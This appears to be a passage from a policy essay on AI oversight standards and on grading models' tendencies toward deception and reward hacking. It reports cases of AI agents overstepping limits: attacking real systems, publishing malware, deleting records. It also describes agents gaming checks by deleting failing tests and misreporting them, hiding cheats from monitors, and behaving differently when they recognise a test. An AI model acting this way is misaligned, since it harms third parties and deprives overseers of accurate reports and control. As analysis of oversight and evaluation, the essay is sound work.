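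A model can also do harm without resisting anybody. No person intervened during the sessions in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems, so the models had no order to disobey. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task. It did find two recurring faults of judgement, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify what the model is doing) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

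Claude Mythos 5 justified publishing malicious software by mistakenly claiming that the internet was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly treated the attack as allowed because the company could be reached from the exercise and had a similar name to the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the session with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

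An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it had found a replica of the entire internet. It eventually noticed its error and stopped at once. That was partly luck, because it continued in most replays.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet examined this case as closely as the others, but it suggests that a tester could give an agent an impossible task and check that it has a way to hand the task back. This test would fit easily into TS 8200, since the proposal for that document mentioned transferring control from the system as well as to it.

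The immediate cause of all four incidents was a configuration error that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. A careful review of control points might well have found the open connection, which is a fair argument for the standards' approach. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because a model should behave properly when other protections fail.

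The assessment also shows that a model's tendencies affect how well a control works. Anthropic tested how its auto-mode program, which approves or blocks an agent's actions, would have handled the sessions. The program would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of a blocked action, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack. A company that has tested a control with one model should therefore retest it before switching to another.

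Applying these standards would not have revealed one of Anthropic's training decisions. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. It now thinks removing them was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

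Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the two versions differed in their stop commands, logs or manuals, so an assessor using TS 8200 or IEEE 7001 would presumably have given them the same result. Anthropic's own alignment tests showed only a small difference between them at the time, and its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Adding a test of tendencies to a standard would therefore not have guaranteed a better outcome.

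### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

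The chapter sorts sources of risk into three lists, a division the technical standards don't make. The first list covers what a model can do and includes "capabilities to evade human oversight". The second covers propensities and includes "harmful resistance to goal modification", misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. The third covers the model's tools and surroundings, including the level of human oversight. TS 8200 and the oversight drafts deal mostly with the third list.

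CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess four specified risks, including loss of control. The code defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That is close to TS 8200's out of control state, but TS 8200 lists possible causes such as a broken connection, while the code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to goal modification.

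The code also covers models that behave well only during tests. Providers must use methods that reduce the risk of deception during evaluations, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Evaluators should have access to the model's activations and chain of thought where appropriate. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so a provider can't dismiss a method just because it is new. The draft standard on risk management, by contrast, uses the phrase for what is already generally accepted.

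The code treats the items on its list as potential sources of risk, which providers have to consider when they identify risks, but it sets no figure for how much power-seeking or deception is acceptable. Providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, just as the designers of the hospital cart chose their own stopping distance. Providers must also justify these criteria and notify the EU's AI Office of the framework that contains them.

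The code is also stricter about capabilities than about propensities. A provider can do less work on a new model if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has passed a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on capability benchmarks, within a small margin of error. For propensities, the code only rules out known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk, and a provider that studies its new model's behavior less closely will know of fewer differences.

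The code covers models, while Article 14 covers high-risk systems. If a bank builds a loan program on an advanced model, the model's provider considers the model's propensities under the code, and the bank arranges for human oversight of the program. The bank needs to know what the model's provider found, since a tendency to work around blocked actions would change which controls the bank should install. Companies that sign the code may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, but TS 8200 and IEEE 7001 contain almost nothing they could use for propensities.

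## Could a model's tendencies be graded by the same methods?

A committee that wanted to cover tendencies could start with a single property, such as "does not deceive its overseers". Much of human oversight depends on it, because a person who relies on an agent's reports can only step in if the reports are honest. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) describes a British government evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

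A tendency to mislead needs a definition before anyone can test for it. Suppose the billing agent has to get the billing program to pass all 40 automatic checks. One check keeps failing, so the agent deletes it and reports "all checks pass". This is true of the 39 that remain, but the developer will believe that all 40 passed. A definition that covers only false statements would miss this case. Requiring an intention to mislead would make the definition hard to apply, since even Anthropic's researchers, with full access to Mythos 5, could say only that they found no evidence of knowing dishonesty.

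For this exercise, a system deceives its overseer if its report leaves her with a false belief about what it did, even though the record of its actions contained the truth. This definition also counts careless omissions as deception, which seems an acceptable drawback if an assessor can apply it.

### An interface condition

ISO/IEC defines controllability in terms of what a system and its controller exchange. A requirement in the same style might read: "The system shows a controller its past actions through a record that the system cannot alter, so that the controller can check any report against the record."

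An assessor could check this in a day by having the agent run known commands, confirming that each appears in the log, and then trying to edit the log with the agent's own passwords. The billing agent passes if the log shows the deleted check, and so does a version that deletes a check every day and never mentions it. Passing shows that an overseer has the means to catch a deception, which is worth having because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

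*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that such records would help. It includes 25 incidents that combine overreach with deception, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had used it.

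But finding the evidence is harder than storing it. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test that Meta's researchers built from 169 records of research agents at work. In 41 of them the agent had cheated, and in the other 128 the researchers had inserted cheating commands into normal runs. A typical record is more than a million characters long. The records average 264 commands, of which typically only one is the cheat. Of the leading models asked to find it, Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. A billing agent that labels its deletion "tidy up old checks" could therefore meet the interface condition and still have a good chance of deceiving its overseer.

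### A ladder of presence tests

IEEE 7001 would grade the same property by whether named features exist. An invented scale for honesty towards overseers might look like this:

| Level | What the assessor looks for | How the deceptive billing agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A published policy that the model should not mislead its overseers | The policy exists, and the agent doesn't follow it |
| 2 | A section in every report for shortcuts and unfinished work | It writes "none" |
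| 3 | A function that answers "did you break any rules?" | It answers "no" |
| 4 | A link from each statement in the report to a log entry | It links to the 39 checks that passed |
| 5 | A separate program that compares reports with the log | The program accepts the label "tidy up old checks" |

An assessor can answer every row with a clear yes or no, but an agent that hides its shortcuts can still reach the top level of the scale. The scale would certify the developer's preparations, much as IEEE's scale for lawyers does.

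The UK's AISI has asked models something close to the level 3 question. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in its cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When the institute asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. All five would get level 3, because that level only requires the model to answer.

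The ladder can still expose some obvious gaps that a developer could easily fix, such as an agent having nowhere to report a shortcut. Levels 4 and 5 would also give an overseer more places to notice an inconsistency. But a buyer would naturally take "level 5 for honesty" to describe the model, when it mostly describes the software and paperwork around it.

### A functional test

The European oversight draft sets requirements for functions such as override, and an assessor can test these functions by following an officer's decision through to its effect. For deception, the effect to test is what the overseer comes to believe. The requirement could read, "When the system has taken a forbidden shortcut or failed at part of its task, a person who reads only its report can tell."

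The tester stages tasks in which something goes wrong, gives the reports to people like the intended overseers, and asks them what happened. A report that said "All checks pass" would fail this test. This version is the best of the three because the tester compares what the readers believe with what happened.

Testers can also stage the situations they want to examine. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used one. Efroni does this because human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable. A tester could also compare each detected shortcut with the agent's report.

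A model's behaviour in a test can depend on how the task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra had access to a chess engine and was told that the aim was to measure its ability to play chess. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, won 19 of them, and never disclosed the engine use in its final output. Hoang thought a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When he added a definition limiting "your own ability" to the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of 5 runs.

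The second result is encouraging about cheating but doesn't measure disclosure, because Astra had nothing to disclose. To measure honesty, a tester has to create situations where the model is certain to have bad news to report, for example by including a check that no program could pass.

A deceptive model can pass this version by recognising the staged tasks and reporting honestly in them. It can also pass if it hides only large failures and the tester stages only small ones. A single honest report proves very little about a tendency, so the tester has to repeat the exercise and count how often the model reports honestly.

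### Gray Swan's measured rate

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, includes a count of this kind for a related property, reward hacking. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

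| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A presence test could not distinguish between these models, since they can presumably all produce a report and answer questions about it. The differences in the table are important to a buyer choosing between the models in the first and last rows.

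Cheating and deceiving an overseer are separate behaviours, though. An agent can take a forbidden shortcut and say so, or do honest work and misreport how it did it. The agent that deleted the file did something wrong and also kept quiet about it, but a single cheating rate doesn't distinguish the act from the concealment. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view in the title, and Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A high cheating rate is therefore a reasonable warning sign for deception, but a low one is much weaker evidence of honesty.

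Averaging also hides where the cheating happens. A score of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 (20 ÷ 25 = 0.8). In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would face cheating in one task out of five. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so buyers can look for such patterns.

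### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a standard required a deception rate below 1%. The reasoning is the same as for the billing agent's 300 stop orders. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no deception in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5% for a rate of 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

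That means 299 runs, or about 300. A single deceptive report during the test raises the number considerably.

| Claimed rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Hoang's five clean chess runs would only support a claim that the rate is below about 45%. That is a striking change from 20 out of 20, but it is far from showing that the behaviour has gone. Even a rate just under 1% could mean nearly 100 misleading reports a year from an agent that completes 10,000 tasks in that time.

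The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is hard to arrange. Running one scenario 300 times mostly shows how the model behaves in that scenario. If a model either always cheats in a given scenario or never does, a perfect score on 25 scenarios amounts to only 25 observations, enough to claim that it cheats in fewer than about 11% of such scenarios. Most models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the top of that range is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" might therefore require writing hundreds of different scenarios.

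Those scenarios also have to resemble the work the model will do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company would therefore learn very little about how a team of agents behaves from a certificate based on tests of single agents.

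A tester also has to detect each failure to count it. If a monitor catches only 60% of deceptive reports, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.6%, and the tester needs about 500 runs with no detected failures instead of 300. AISI used an automated monitor to count cheating and calls its results lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

### When the model recognises the test

More runs don't help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Suppose an agent deceives its overseer in 5% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises four tests out of five. The tester would see a rate of 1%. If she ran 300 tests and saw no deception, only about 60 of them would be informative, and 60 clean runs support a claim that the rate is below 5%, not below 1%. If the agent recognised every test, the 300 runs would show nothing about its behaviour on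 real tasks. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the agent recognised.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) gives this worry some empirical support. Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test material from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This showed that models could often recognise a test, but not that they behaved differently as a result.

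Schoen and colleagues supplied that evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that awareness of being tested made covert behaviour less likely and unawareness made it more likely, so they couldn't rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement. Anyone who certified the trained model based on the 0.4% wouldn't have known how much of that result came from honesty and how much from the model recognising the test.

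Checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests only partly solves the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in that reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

Tests can also overstate how badly a model behaves in ordinary use. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while maintaining that they were simulated, and a model that believes it is in an exercise may act more recklessly than it would at work. Testers therefore can't just add a safety margin to the measured rate, because they don't know whether it is too high or too low. Building tests from records of ordinary work should make them harder to recognise. Counting misleading reports in actual use avoids the problem, but the results come late.

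### The case for grading anyway

People who favour early grading can point to IEEE 7001. Winfield and colleagues set some levels beyond what designers could achieve in 2021, expected to revise them, and thought assessment was especially worthwhile where it exposed gaps. They also observed that a system that reaches level 1 for no group is unlikely to be transparent enough. A rough scale can also be useful for tendencies, since rejecting a model that cheats in most of its runs doesn't require precise measurement.

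Waiting also carries risks. Langer and colleagues warned that without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and the same would surely be true of a developer's assurance that its model is honest. According to Faisal, Gray Swan argues for public, independent tests because most safety data comes from developers.

The main worry about grading a model's tendencies this way is false assurance. Winfield and colleagues share this worry, and have warned that a bare claim of compliance misleads and that explanations can make people over-confident. Soler Garrido and colleagues, who reviewed IEEE's standards for the European Commission, preferred mature and robust methods for the AI Act, and tests of deception do not yet fit that description.

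The government institutes that measure cheating take a middle position, publishing figures but restricting what readers may conclude from them. NIST, the American standards agency, describes its figures as detections by its current tool "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Buyers would tend to miss that caveat if the result were a certificate, because they see the word "certified" and not the notes on method.

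Developers may also train their models to pass the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but technical standards normally include published tests that every manufacturer can apply before an assessor arrives. Publishing the test is harmless for a stop button, because preparing for it improves the button, but a model trained on published scenarios may learn to be honest only in those scenarios.

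Exam boards deal with this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. A standard could specify how to write scenarios, how many to use and how to report the results, and testing laboratories could write the scenarios and replace them regularly. Developers would have to trust the laboratory, so the standard would also need rules on financial conflicts of interest. Gray Swan, for example, funds its own public evaluations under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

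On balance, the objections weigh heavily against setting a pass mark but much less against publishing a measurement. A useful entry for the billing agent might read: "2 misleading reports in 300 staged tasks, from 60 scenarios; single agents only; the monitor caught 70% of planted cases; the share of tests the agent recognised is unknown." A company could reasonably reject an agent because of a bad entry, but it should be more cautious about relying on a good one when deciding whether to give an agent its customer list and passwords.
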